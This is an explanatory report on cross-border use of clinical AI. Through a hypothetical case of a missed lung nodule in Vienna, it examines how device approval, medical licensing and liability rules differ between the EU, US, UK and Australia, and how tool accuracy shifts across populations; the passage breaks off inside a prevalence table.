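# Cross-border use of clinical AI when approval and liability rules do not match

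## What happens when clinical AI and its patient belong to different countries?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help detect, diagnose, predict or manage disease in individual patients. Much of it analyses medical images. A typical tool scores each suspicious spot on a scan and marks those above a threshold for a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans) to check. The United States, the European Union, Australia and South Korea all regulate such software as a medical device, so a manufacturer generally needs official permission to sell it. Regulators call this permission authorisation, clearance or certification, among other terms, but this report uses "approval" for all of them.

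An approval is usually valid only in the country that gave it, or across the EU if it is a European one, but medical care crosses borders. Patients fly abroad for treatment, hospitals send scans to specialists in other countries, doctors log in to software that runs on foreign servers, and anyone with a phone can upload a picture to an app. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that countries have mostly built their digital healthcare rules separately, and that the rules often lag behind the technology. When a tool makes a mistake on a foreign patient, the approval, the doctor's licence and the law on compensation may therefore come from different countries, and it may not be obvious which country's rules apply.

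### The Vienna case

In a hypothetical case, a woman who lives in Vienna has a CT scan of her chest. An AI tool searches the images for lung nodules, small growths that are usually harmless but can be early cancer, and marks nothing, although a nodule is present. A year later the nodule has grown, and her doctors diagnose a lung cancer that would have been easier to treat at the time of the first scan.

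The tool's American manufacturer has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market it as an aid for radiologists who read chest CTs. The tool lacks the CE mark that shows a device meets EU law, and Austria is in the EU.

There are at least four ways for an American tool to end up reading this woman's scan.

| Variant | What happens | Who uses the tool | What crosses the border |
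|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | She travels to a Boston clinic, which scans her and reads the scan | A Boston radiologist | The patient |
| (b) | A Vienna hospital scans her and sends the images to Boston | A Boston radiologist | The scan |
| (c) | Her doctor in Vienna runs the tool online | A Vienna doctor | The use of the software |
| (d) | She uploads her scan to a consumer app, hosted abroad, that runs the tool | The patient herself | The scan, with no clinician involved |

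The software makes the same mistake in every variant, but the patient's legal position changes. Variant (a) is nearly a domestic American case, because a US clinic used a US-cleared tool on someone who was in the US. The main foreign element is her home address, which starts to matter when she goes home and wants to sue. In (b), both the doctor and the software are foreign to her. In (c), her doctor is local and only the software is foreign. Variant (d) is the most unusual, because nobody with a medical licence looked at the scan and a tool that the FDA cleared for radiologists went straight to a lay person.

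### Three systems of rules

Three bodies of law apply in this case. Product approval determines whether the manufacturer may market the device for this use. Licensing determines whether the doctor may practise on patients in this territory. Liability applies only after something has gone wrong, when a court or a settlement decides who pays for the harm. Different institutions run the three systems, and a favourable decision in one settles very little in the others.

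EU law explicitly separates the approval of a device from the licensing of a doctor, which is one of these separations. An article of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires devices used to provide remote diagnostic services to people in the Union to comply with the regulation, "without prejudice to national law regarding the exercise of the medical profession". National law, here Austria's, therefore still decides who may practise medicine. A CE mark for the tool would not give the Boston radiologist in variant (b) any right to practise on patients in Vienna, and the Vienna doctor's Austrian licence in variant (c) does not replace a missing CE mark.

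Licensing requirements can also depend on factors unrelated to the software. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are examples from the Gulf states, which send many patients to American hospitals. According to *Cross-border telemedicine and remote second opinion services provided by U.S. hospitals* (Fowler, 2021), as of late 2021 Saudi Arabia did not explicitly require foreign doctors to hold a Saudi licence to advise a Saudi doctor. To treat a Saudi patient directly by video, they needed a Saudi licence and the oversight of an official telemedicine centre. In Kuwait, the requirement depended on where the treatment would happen. A foreign doctor needed a Kuwaiti licence to write a second opinion directly to a patient for treatment in Kuwait, but might not need one if the patient was going to be treated abroad. Two identical reports on the same scan, prepared with the same AI tool, could therefore have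 different licensing requirements.

Liability is different because it rests mostly on law written without clinical AI in mind. Chambers lists the usual grounds for a claim as contract, tort (the general law of civil wrongs) and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. Claims against doctors usually rest on malpractice, commonly defined as a physician's failure to comply with customary medical practice (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022, *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability*). This test concerns the physician's conduct, and a radiologist can misuse a lawful tool, for instance by glancing at an unmarked scan and signing it off. Someone can also break the rules on devices without causing any harm, in which case there is nothing to compensate.

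The results differ across the four variants. In (a), approval and licensing both appear to be in order, but the woman may still have a good claim. In (b), the tool is cleared in the country where it runs and the radiologist is licensed in the state where she sits, but the patient is in Austria, so both approval and licensing are uncertain. In (c), the doctor is properly licensed, but there is doubt about the device. In (d), there is no clinician to license, so any protection the woman has must come from product and liability rules.

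### How a device gets its approval

A device is always approved for a stated use. EU law calls this the intended purpose, and the manufacturer states it. *Intended purpose and classification*, a page from the Finnish medicines regulator Fimea, quotes the legal definition, which is the use for which a device is intended according to the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The American counterpart is the "indications for use". For the Vienna tool, the stated use would be something like "helps radiologists find nodules on chest CTs of adults". EU law defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer has stated, and forbids advertising that suggests any other use.

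The intended purpose also helps determine a device's risk class, which decides how much scrutiny the device gets. The US has three classes. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* lists an elastic bandage as an example of a device exempt from review before sale. The highest class, class III, covers devices that support life, go inside the body or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Devices that need review can take one of three main routes.

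For **510(k) clearance**, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA's *Step 3* explains this as having the same intended use and technological characteristics. The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), so a new device's clearance can rest on a long chain of comparisons. Only some 510(k) applications have to include clinical evidence.

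**De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but whose risks the regulator can control without the strictest procedure.

Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval. The manufacturer must supply scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use, and may not rely on another product's data.

Nearly all American clinical AI has come through the first route. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's public list up to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances. The FDA issued 331 of the authorisations in 2025 alone. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from 2023 to 2025. These figures count authorisations, not distinct products, so an updated version with its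 own submission number is counted again. The FDA also warns on the page that carries the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries. The lung nodule tool in the Vienna case, which is assumed to have a 510(k) clearance, is therefore a very ordinary piece of clinical AI.

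In Europe, a manufacturer uses a CE mark to declare that its device meets EU law, and no central agency like the FDA clears devices one by one. The European Commission (2025) describes four risk classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk), and says that, depending on the class, the manufacturer must involve a notified body before it can affix the mark. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess whether devices meet the law, and manufacturers pay for this service. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that almost all medical device software falls in class IIa or above, where a notified body takes part. The manufacturer of a tool like the one in Vienna therefore could not declare compliance without an outside assessment.

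The regulation also requires a clinical evaluation as part of showing that a device conforms, whereas a manufacturer can often obtain a 510(k) clearance without clinical evidence. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the European definition of clinical data includes published studies of an equivalent device. An American reviewer compares the tool with its predicate, while a European notified body compares it with a list of general safety and performance requirements, so passing one review does not prove that the tool would pass the other.

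The tool may lack a CE mark because the manufacturer applied and failed, or because it never applied, either because Europe was not worth the cost or because it planned to start with the American market. The missing mark alone therefore does not establish that the tool is inadequate. Some countries accept foreign approvals or partly rely on them, but the FDA describes the devices on its AI list only as authorised for marketing in the United States.

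The European rules are also under revision. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations, and the European Parliament was due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) in the Spanish medical publication Redacción Médica. The changes to the risk classes for software look small, and according to Solicitors Journal they largely confirm what manufacturers had already concluded. The proposal would also have taken medical devices out of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but the Council and the Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep them fully inside it, as reported in *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a running commentary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

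### What an approval leaves open

People easily mistake an approval for a general certificate of quality. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt et al., 2026), written by FDA staff who were not speaking for the agency, warns against this. It points out that many imaging devices enter the US market with very general indications, on the strength of laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality. Nobody can therefore assume that the FDA has evaluated every use of such a device, and the paper adds that no review before sale can foresee everything that might make it fail.

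One example shows that a better-looking image can be less useful. In a CT study of liver tumours, three readers compared conventionally reconstructed standard-dose scans with low-dose scans reconstructed by AI software. They rated the AI images slightly higher, with an average of 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but found only 136 of 161 tumours on them, compared with 159 on the conventional images. Because the study changed the dose and the software together, we can't tell how much of the loss was due to each.

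That software makes the image that a nodule finder then searches, so one scan can pass through both. In variant (b), and in (c) and (d) if she has had her scan at home, the American tool works on images from an Austrian scanner, with whatever reconstruction software the Austrian hospital uses. A change of country therefore brings new equipment as well as new patients. Delfino and colleagues note that AI methods for making and enhancing images assume new data will resemble the data from their development, and that common quality checks may miss the failure when it does not. Palaniappan, Lin and colleagues (2024), who review seven jurisdictions in *Gaps in the Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise see a high chance that an AI device will behave differently in practice than in the testing that led to its approval.

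Reviewers who approve a tool do not assess the clinician who will use it either. They may check whether the instructions suit a radiologist, but they do not know which radiologist will read the scan, how tired she will be at the end of the list, or whether she will look again at images on which the tool has marked nothing. The EU regulation defines a "user" as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, regardless of skill. Employers and licensing bodies decide whether that person was fit to use it, as does a court if something goes wrong.

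The manufacturer and the hospital can still be sued over a tool that has 510(k) clearance. Chambers recommends that companies obtain the necessary approvals to reduce their legal exposure, but it also lists five other precautions, including adherence to industry standards, documented testing, quality surveillance and contracts that assign responsibilities. These would be unnecessary if approval gave immunity. For the woman in Vienna, the tool's clearance will probably be evidence in the manufacturer's favour, but it will not end the case.

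### How much care crosses borders

The best public figures on foreign patients in American hospitals are old and come from the US Cooperative for International Patient Programs (USCIPP), an association of hospitals with international departments. USCIPP (2020) reported 57,190 international patients at 50 organisations in 2017–2018, and 87,350 outpatient visits at the 34 organisations that gave a number. For the following year, USCIPP (2021) reported 155,015 outpatient visits from only 25 organisations, and $2.9 billion in revenue at list prices. Visits may not have grown by three quarters in a year, because the totals depend on which hospitals answer, and one very large clinic can change them substantially. The figures therefore indicate a rough scale of tens of thousands of patients a year, but not a trend. NCHL, the association's parent body, says in *US Cooperative for International Patient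 Programs (USCIPP)* that it reports the annual results back to member hospitals, which helps to explain why the public figures are not more recent.

Remote care is closer to variant (b). The USCIPP survey that Fowler published in 2021 covers July 2019 to June 2020 and includes responses from 54 US hospitals and health systems. Of these, 63% provided telemedicine to international patients and 74% provided remote second opinions, in which a specialist reviews a patient's records. Rowland and colleagues later cited the 74% figure as the share of hospitals offering "teleconsults", which suggests live conversations, but the usual format in the survey was a written report.

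The practice was smaller than those percentages suggest. The 28 hospitals that gave any written second opinions to foreign patients gave a median of 35 in the year, fewer than one a week. The 22 that held any live consultations held a median of 17.5. These were also hospitals with an international department, so the share among all American hospitals would surely be lower. Most of the period fell before the pandemic changed habits. Fowler reports that in late 2021 the hospitals broadly felt remote services were becoming more important to their work with foreign partners, but gives no later count.

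He also describes how hospitals use these services in ways that complicate the neat division of the Vienna case. A remote opinion can help a patient and her local doctor decide whether to travel, and the foreign hospital can follow up with her by video after treatment. One patient could easily pass through variant (b), then (a), then (b) again, with the same hospital and perhaps the same software, but under different rules at each stage.

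Outside the US the evidence is patchier. *Inter-Country Doctor-to-Doctor Telemedicine Conferences/Consultations Following COVID-19*, a survey of Japan's national university hospitals, found that 14 of 42 had run international programmes since the start of the pandemic. The topic they named most often was public health, so much of this was probably discussion among colleagues rather than the reading of individual patients' scans. *Trend in Devices and Digital Tools for Remote Consultation* reviewed 99 studies in which medical staff consulted specialists at a distance. Of these, 39 were international, and 11 of those involved requests from poorer countries to richer ones. These figures reflect only what researchers chose to write about, but they do show that remote consultation across borders is an established practice, and that some of it exists because the specialist is not available at home.

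None of these figures shows how often AI was involved in the care. These hospital surveys also miss variants (c) and (d), because a doctor's login or a patient's upload does not pass through a foreign hospital's international office. These variants may well grow fastest, since they need no travel or partnership between hospitals, but that is a guess.

In the literature up to 2024, court decisions offer little help. Rowland and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found no case in which a court had heard a malpractice claim over direct-to-consumer telehealth, which suggests that in the US the parties settle most of these claims privately. For errors involving AI, they report legal scholars' predictions, which they say case law has yet to test, and a study in which 2,000 US adults acted as jurors in simulated malpractice claims. The mock jurors agreed with the scholars that a doctor should be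 liable for harm after ignoring correct, standard advice from an AI system. They were more lenient than the scholars expected towards a doctor who had followed wrong advice that fell outside the standard of care. Newer judgments may exist, but the woman in Vienna would first need to know which country's law governs her claim. Palaniappan and colleagues still listed that as an open question for any patient whose doctor is in another country.

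## When does a tool need approval where the patient lives?

Whether a clinical AI tool needs approval where the patient lives depends on what triggers that country's device law. A scanner sold to a hospital in Vienna needs European approval, but an AI tool can be used to examine a patient in Vienna without being sold in Austria. EU law covers remote use as well as sale, so a tool that a Boston clinic uses to diagnose patients in Austria must comply with it, unless the patients travel to Boston. American, British and Australian law have no rule as explicit, so more depends there on what counts as supplying software.

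### Europe's rule for remote diagnosis

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), allows a device to go on the market or into service only if the device complies with it. This rule alone would not cover a Boston clinic that runs a nodule finder on its own servers, even if half of its scans come from Vienna, because the clinic sells no device in Europe.

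Article 6 fills the gap. Its first paragraph covers a device offered online to a person or organisation established in the Union, such as a website where doctors upload scans. Its second paragraph covers a device "not placed on the market but used in the context of a commercial activity" to provide such a person or organisation with a remote diagnostic or therapeutic service. Both kinds of device must comply with the regulation, so the Vienna tool needs a clinical evaluation, a notified body's assessment and a CE mark.

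Variant (b), in which the Vienna hospital sends the scan to Boston, fits the second paragraph closely. The Boston clinic uses the tool to provide a diagnosis and delivers it electronically to an organisation established in the Union. The paragraph also covers free services and intermediaries, so it would still apply if the clinic waived its fee or worked through an agency. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the same regulation, reads the rule this way. According to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Distance Sales/Online sales/E-commerce*, anyone who offers such a service must have a copy of the device's EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's statement that the device meets EU law.

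An authority can demand the declaration from the clinic, but only the manufacturer can draw one up, and the manufacturer may not know that its American customer reads Austrian scans. A clinic without a declaration has to either stop using the tool for European work or turn that work away.

Article 6 depends on where the recipient of the service is, which may not be where the patient lives. In variant (b) the Vienna hospital receives the service, so Article 6 would apply just as well if the patient were a Japanese tourist who had fallen ill in Austria. If an Austrian woman had her scan at a hospital in Zurich, and that hospital sent it to Boston, the recipient would be the Swiss hospital, which is outside the Union. One could still argue that the service reaches her through an intermediary, but the case for applying Article 6 would be much weaker.

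Some of the wording is open to argument. A hospital with a price list for second opinions is clearly engaged in a commercial activity. A radiologist who looks at one scan as a favour to a colleague hardly is, and a free research partnership between two universities falls somewhere in between. The word "established" suits a company better than a patient. For a patient, it presumably means living in the EU rather than passing through.

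Variant (a), in which she travels to Boston, falls outside Article 6. The article takes its definition of an online service from a 2015 EU directive, which covers only services provided at a distance. An annex to the directive lists examples of services that don't count, including a medical examination with electronic equipment at a doctor's surgery where the patient is physically present. The woman could take her report home and show it to doctors in Vienna without the tool needing a CE mark. But if she has her next scan in Vienna and the Boston clinic reads it remotely to compare the two, the clinic is providing a service at a distance and Article 6 applies.

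### Tools that a hospital builds for itself

If a hospital trains its own nodule finder, Article 5(5) exempts the tool from most of the regulation. The tool must still meet the general safety and performance requirements that apply to it, or the hospital must explain publicly which ones the tool does not fully meet. The hospital must also have an appropriate quality management system, document the design, and review its experience with the tool in use. The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale.

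This exemption is only for health institutions established in the Union, so the Boston clinic can't use it. A hospital in Vienna would probably struggle most with the condition that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. Several companies already sell CE-marked nodule finders, so the hospital would have to show why these fail its patients, perhaps because many have scarring that the tools mistake for nodules.

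The hospital must not transfer the tool to another legal entity. It could not give a copy to a separately owned hospital in Graz, but it could probably use the tool to read scans that Graz sends to Vienna, because the tool would stay where it was made and the text has no condition on where the images come from.

### The AI Act follows the output

The AI Act has its own territorial test. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the text after this year's changes. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In variant (b), the manufacturer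 is the provider and the Boston clinic is the deployer.

What counts as the output is less clear. A radiologist in Boston looks at the tool's result and writes a report, which the clinic sends to a hospital in Vienna. On a narrow reading, the radiologist used the output in Boston and the hospital received only a human opinion. This reading is weaker if the clinic also sends the marked-up images, and weaker still if the report repeats the tool's measurements.

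The Act's introductory recitals favour a wider reading. Recital 22 describes an organisation in the Union that contracts work out to an operator abroad, who runs an AI system on data from the Union and sends back the output. To prevent circumvention, the Act should apply to the extent that the output is intended for use in the Union. This case is close to variant (b), although the recital does not mention a professional between the AI system and the customer.

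The word "intended" also matters in variant (a). The Act probably doesn't apply to a Boston clinic that treats whoever walks in, because the clinic does not, in any ordinary sense, produce its reports for use in the Union. Read literally, though, Article 2(1)(c) might cover any clinic in the world whose patient takes an AI-assisted report back to Austria. In variant (d), the Act covers the app's provider but places no duties on the woman herself, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

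### Where EU law stands in December 2026

The Medical Device Regulation already applies in full, so the tool needs a CE mark in every variant that Article 6 covers. The AI Act's main duties for medical devices, which cover areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, do not apply yet. They are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that require third-party assessment, so most clinical AI will be subject to them.

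The agreement of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices inside the EU AI Act despite the Commission's proposal. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, machinery got a full exemption from direct application of the Act, while medical devices got a more limited mechanism. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July.

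The final text, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, matches that description. It still lists the device regulation among the laws whose products the Act covers directly, and moves only machinery to the list with lighter treatment. The duties for high-risk AI in devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. A new Article 2(13) allows some duties to lapse where device law already gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and which systems. Until it does, manufacturers won't know how much of the Act they will have to follow.

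There is also a grace period. A manufacturer that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the EU market before the deadline can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The tool in the Vienna case has never been lawfully on sale in Europe, so its manufacturer would need a CE mark before August 2028 to benefit. The manufacturer would then have a reason to avoid changing the software, even though retraining improves it.

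The separate reform of the device regulation is unfinished. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The full Parliament must still vote and then agree a text with the member states.

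This second reform could reopen the question that the first one seemed to settle. After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned about exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its warning suggests that an exemption for devices is still under consideration, so a company planning for August 2028 should not treat this summer's result as permanent.

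### The United States and the practice of medicine

American device law applies to the movement of products in commerce. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits anyone from introducing a misbranded device into interstate commerce, which includes trade between a US state and a foreign country. A device that needs a 510(k) clearance and lacks one is misbranded. A European company that lets doctors in Boston log in to an uncleared nodule finder therefore can't use the location of its servers in Frankfurt as a defense.

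The statute, however, has no counterpart to Article 6(2). Suppose the Vienna case were reversed, and a Boston hospital sent a scan to an Austrian radiologist who read it with a CE-marked tool that the FDA had never cleared. The software would stay in Austria and only the report would enter the United States, so arguably no device would have entered American commerce. The same arrangement in the other direction clearly requires European approval.

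People sometimes answer such questions with the slogan that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. The slogan is based on section 1006 of the Act, which protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with that patient. A Boston radiologist may run the nodule finder on a type of patient outside its cleared indications if she judges that it will help. She takes professional responsibility for this choice, and the FDA does not second-guess it.

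The section protects doctors only when they use a "legally marketed" device, which excludes any device that needed clearance and never got it. The section does not protect the seller. A manufacturer may not ship an uncleared tool on the ground that its customers are doctors, and it may not promote a cleared tool for uses outside the clearance.

The rule also has no effect in Austria, where Article 6 still requires the device to comply. A Boston radiologist who is free under American law to use the tool as she sees fit may still be using a non-compliant device when she uses it on a scan from Vienna.

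### Britain, Australia and personal import

Great Britain still bases its device law on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented EU directives that predate the current EU regulation and had no equivalent of its Article 6(2). A foreign company that offers its software to British doctors or patients has to meet the British rules and appoint a responsible person in the UK. A foreign clinic that uses the software in-house and sends back only a report has a better argument that it has placed nothing on the British market. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so the answer could be different there.

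A device generally has to appear in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before anyone supplies it in Australia. The entry must have a sponsor, a person or company in Australia who is legally responsible for the device. Software hosted abroad still needs a sponsor if its customers are Australian. As in Britain, the rule is harder to apply to a foreign radiologist who uses the software at her own desk.

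Personal import is a traditional exception for people who buy a foreign product for their own use, and the United States, Britain and Australia treat it differently. The FDA's policy is to sometimes let in small quantities of unapproved products for personal use, but this gives the buyer no legal right and is based on the assumption that nobody is promoting the product to Americans. British rules apply mainly to suppliers of devices, so a patient who obtains one for herself faces little legal risk. Australia had a formal exemption but removed software from it in February 2021, so a foreign developer can no longer defend an unregistered app by arguing that each Australian user imports it individually.

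Australia's choice makes sense. Customs officers can count the items in a parcel and judge whether one person could use them all, but they can't make that check for an app, which a million people can each import on the same afternoon by downloading it.

### The four variants

| Variant | Who must comply | With what | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She travels to Boston | The manufacturer | US clearance, which it has; no EU approval | High for device law; fairly high for the AI Act |
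| (b) Vienna sends her scan to Boston | The Boston clinic, which must be able to produce a declaration that only the manufacturer can make | Article 6(2) of the device regulation; the AI Act's device duties from August 2028 | High for device law if the clinic offers such readings as a service; moderate for the AI Act |
| (c) Her Vienna doctor runs the tool online | The manufacturer; the doctor also has duties under the AI Act | Articles 5 and 6(1) of the device regulation; the AI Act's device duties from August 2028 | High if the manufacturer offers the tool in Austria; low if the doctor evaded a block |
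| (d) She uses a consumer app | Whoever offers the app under its own name | Article 6(1), with approval for use by lay people; the AI Act's device duties from August 2028 | High if the app claims to find disease; lower if it claims only to inform |

Variants (a) and (b) can involve the same clinic, radiologist, software and patient. The only difference is that the patient crosses the Atlantic in (a) and her scan does in (b), yet the tool is lawful in (a) and unlawful in (b). This can be defended because a patient who flies to Boston knows she has chosen American medicine, while a patient whose hospital outsources its night-time readings may never learn that her scan left Austria. She can reasonably expect whatever happens to it to meet Austrian standards.

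The law also produces some perverse results. If a Vienna hospital wants its patient to benefit from an American tool without a CE mark, it can lawfully advise her to travel to the clinic, which is expensive and may be hard on a sick person. But it can't spend a minute sending her file and have the clinic run the tool on it, however good the tool is.

Variant (d) also gives the results straight to the patient, which is a different intended purpose in Europe and would normally need a new clearance in the United States. The app's operator can't rely on the manufacturer's 510(k) in either place.

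### One product, several approved versions

Even in variant (b), a CE mark on the product's brochure may not settle the matter, because software often has several approved versions under the same name.

When a tool's approval differs between countries, the intended purpose is a common reason. The FDA has separate categories for software that finds suspicious spots, software that estimates how likely they are to be cancer and software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. A manufacturer might obtain American clearance only for finding nodules and a European certificate that also covers the cancer estimate, then hide the estimate in the American version. The definition of "adult" can also differ. Under American device law, patients up to the age of 21 are paediatric, so a tool cleared for adults in Boston may exclude a 20-year-old whom a Vienna hospital would treat as an adult.

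Risk classes also lead manufacturers to sell different versions of a tool in Europe and the United States. In Europe, software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A manufacturer can sometimes stay in a lower class by making narrower claims, for example by limiting the tool to less serious conditions. The American version does not need that limit if its US class and predicate allow broader use.

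Updates are probably the main reason versions diverge over time. A manufacturer in the United States can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, if the plan covers retraining its nodule finder on scans from a new brand of scanner, the manufacturer can run the agreed tests and release the update.

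In Europe, a notified body must review significant changes to a device it has certified. The AI Act is more lenient about planned updates, since Osborne Clarke's text defines a "substantial modification" as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. But this definition only determines when a system needs a new assessment under the AI Act, so a significant change still needs review under device law even if it was planned.

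Suppose the manufacturer does have a CE mark, and retrains the tool in March. Its American customers get the update in April under the change control plan, and its European customers get it in November, when the notified body has finished its review. From April to November, the Boston clinic runs a version that isn't approved for Europe. If the clinic reads a scan from Vienna in June, it uses a device that doesn't comply with the regulation, even though the manufacturer sells a compliant version under the same name. The clinic would need to keep the older version running for European scans, or at least know that there are two versions.

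### Why developers block countries

A developer that doesn't want to meet a country's rules can refuse to serve people there. OpenAI did this in January 2026 when it launched ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot where people can connect medical records and wellness apps. It limited early access to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and offered medical record connections only in the United States. The same month, Anthropic announced that subscribers in the United States could connect their health records to its chatbot, Claude.

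Device law could plausibly explain these limits, but neither announcement cited it. European data protection law is strict about health information, and the record connections depend on American data networks that have no single European equivalent. OpenAI also stated that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If regulators accept that statement, the product may not be a medical device.

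Tools for clinicians often screen users by profession instead of location. OpenEvidence, an American search tool for doctors, built its free access around the National Provider Identifier, a number that American clinicians have but a doctor in Vienna does not. American law regulates such tools less strictly than European law. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exclusion would not cover a nodule finder. But a text-based tool can be unregulated in Boston and a class IIa device in Vienna, and its developer may decide that offering it in Austria isn't worth the effort.

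A website that blocks users by country usually judges location by the internet connection, whereas Article 6 concerns people and organisations established in the Union. The block would therefore stop an American tourist in Vienna but not the woman from Vienna when she is in a New York hotel. A doctor can also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection appear to come from another country. The developer then has a fair argument that it never offered her the tool, but the argument would be much less convincing if the developer charged an Austrian credit card every month.

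Blocking a health product doesn't block the general chatbot, so someone in Austria who can't open ChatGPT Health can still describe symptoms to ordinary ChatGPT. The approval rules depend on what a manufacturer says its product is for, so a company has to meet more legal requirements when it openly designs a product for health.

### Can regulators reach a provider abroad?

A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a device on the market there. The representative has to keep the device's documents available, pass on complaints and cooperate with the authorities. If the manufacturer has neglected its duties, the representative is legally liable with it for defective devices. Regulators therefore have someone within the EU to hold responsible, but a company that ignores European law has no reason to appoint a representative.

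Authorities have other powers over such companies. Under Article 6(4), a member state may order an online provider to stop its activity on public health grounds. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation also lets authorities require the removal of online content about a dangerous product or, if that fails, have internet companies restrict access to the site. These powers suit variant (d), where an authority could approach the app store that distributes the app instead of its distant operator.

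Since 2012 the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to violations committed abroad if the product was intended for import into the United States. Foreign manufacturers that export there must also name a US agent. The FDA usually acts against a foreign firm by stopping its goods at the border, but this does not block software delivered through a browser. The agency can still send a warning letter, which a company has good reason to take seriously if it hopes to obtain US clearance one day.

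In practice, regulators will probably act against whoever is local. In variant (c) that is the doctor in Vienna, and in variant (b) it is the hospital that sent the scan. Neither made the tool, but both have premises in Austria and a reputation to protect, and the hospital can write a CE-mark requirement into its contract with Boston. The Boston clinic faces little risk from Austrian inspectors unless it has an office, assets or a partner in Europe. Liability law separately determines how the missing approval affects a claim for compensation.

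Variant (d) is the hardest to police because no hospital signed a contract, no doctor logged in, and the operator may be a small company that can reopen under a new name within days. If the operator keeps its app off the main app stores and takes payment in cryptocurrency, an Austrian authority may only be able to block its website, and anyone with a VPN can get around the block.

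## Does a tool approved on one population work on another?

A clinical AI tool's legal status does not determine how accurately it reads a foreign patient's scan. The best evidence of accuracy comes from external validation, in which researchers test a finished tool on patients from a hospital that played no part in building it. Many tools still rank sicker patients above healthier ones fairly well, but they go wrong more often when converting a score into a yes or a no, often because of the scanner rather than the patient.

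### Ranking, thresholds and stated risks

Discrimination is how well a tool's scores rank patients with a disease above patients without it. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

To turn a score into a result that a radiologist can act on, the manufacturer chooses an operating point, the score above which the tool reports a finding. This choice fixes the tool's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it flags) and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag). A lower operating point catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

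Calibration matters when a tool estimates risk. If the tool is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the disease.

A tool can keep its discrimination abroad and lose the other two. Suppose the nodule finder in the Vienna case marks anything that scores 50 or more, and that images from the Austrian scanner lower every score by 20 points. A nodule that would have scored 60 on a Boston scanner now scores 40, and the tool does not mark it. The AUC is unchanged because the scores stay in the same order, so a study that reported only the AUC would not reveal the problem.

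The results were similar for a Korean tool that looks for a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a letter titled *Reply*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the Korean company Medical AI, report an AUC of 0.973 on the patients used in development and 0.96 in Kenya. The threshold from development did not carry over, and they recommend setting it on local data. They could not check calibration properly in their own screening study because only 32 participants had the condition.

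### What prevalence does to a result

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. It changes how likely a result is to be correct, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows results for 1,000 patients when both are 90%.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
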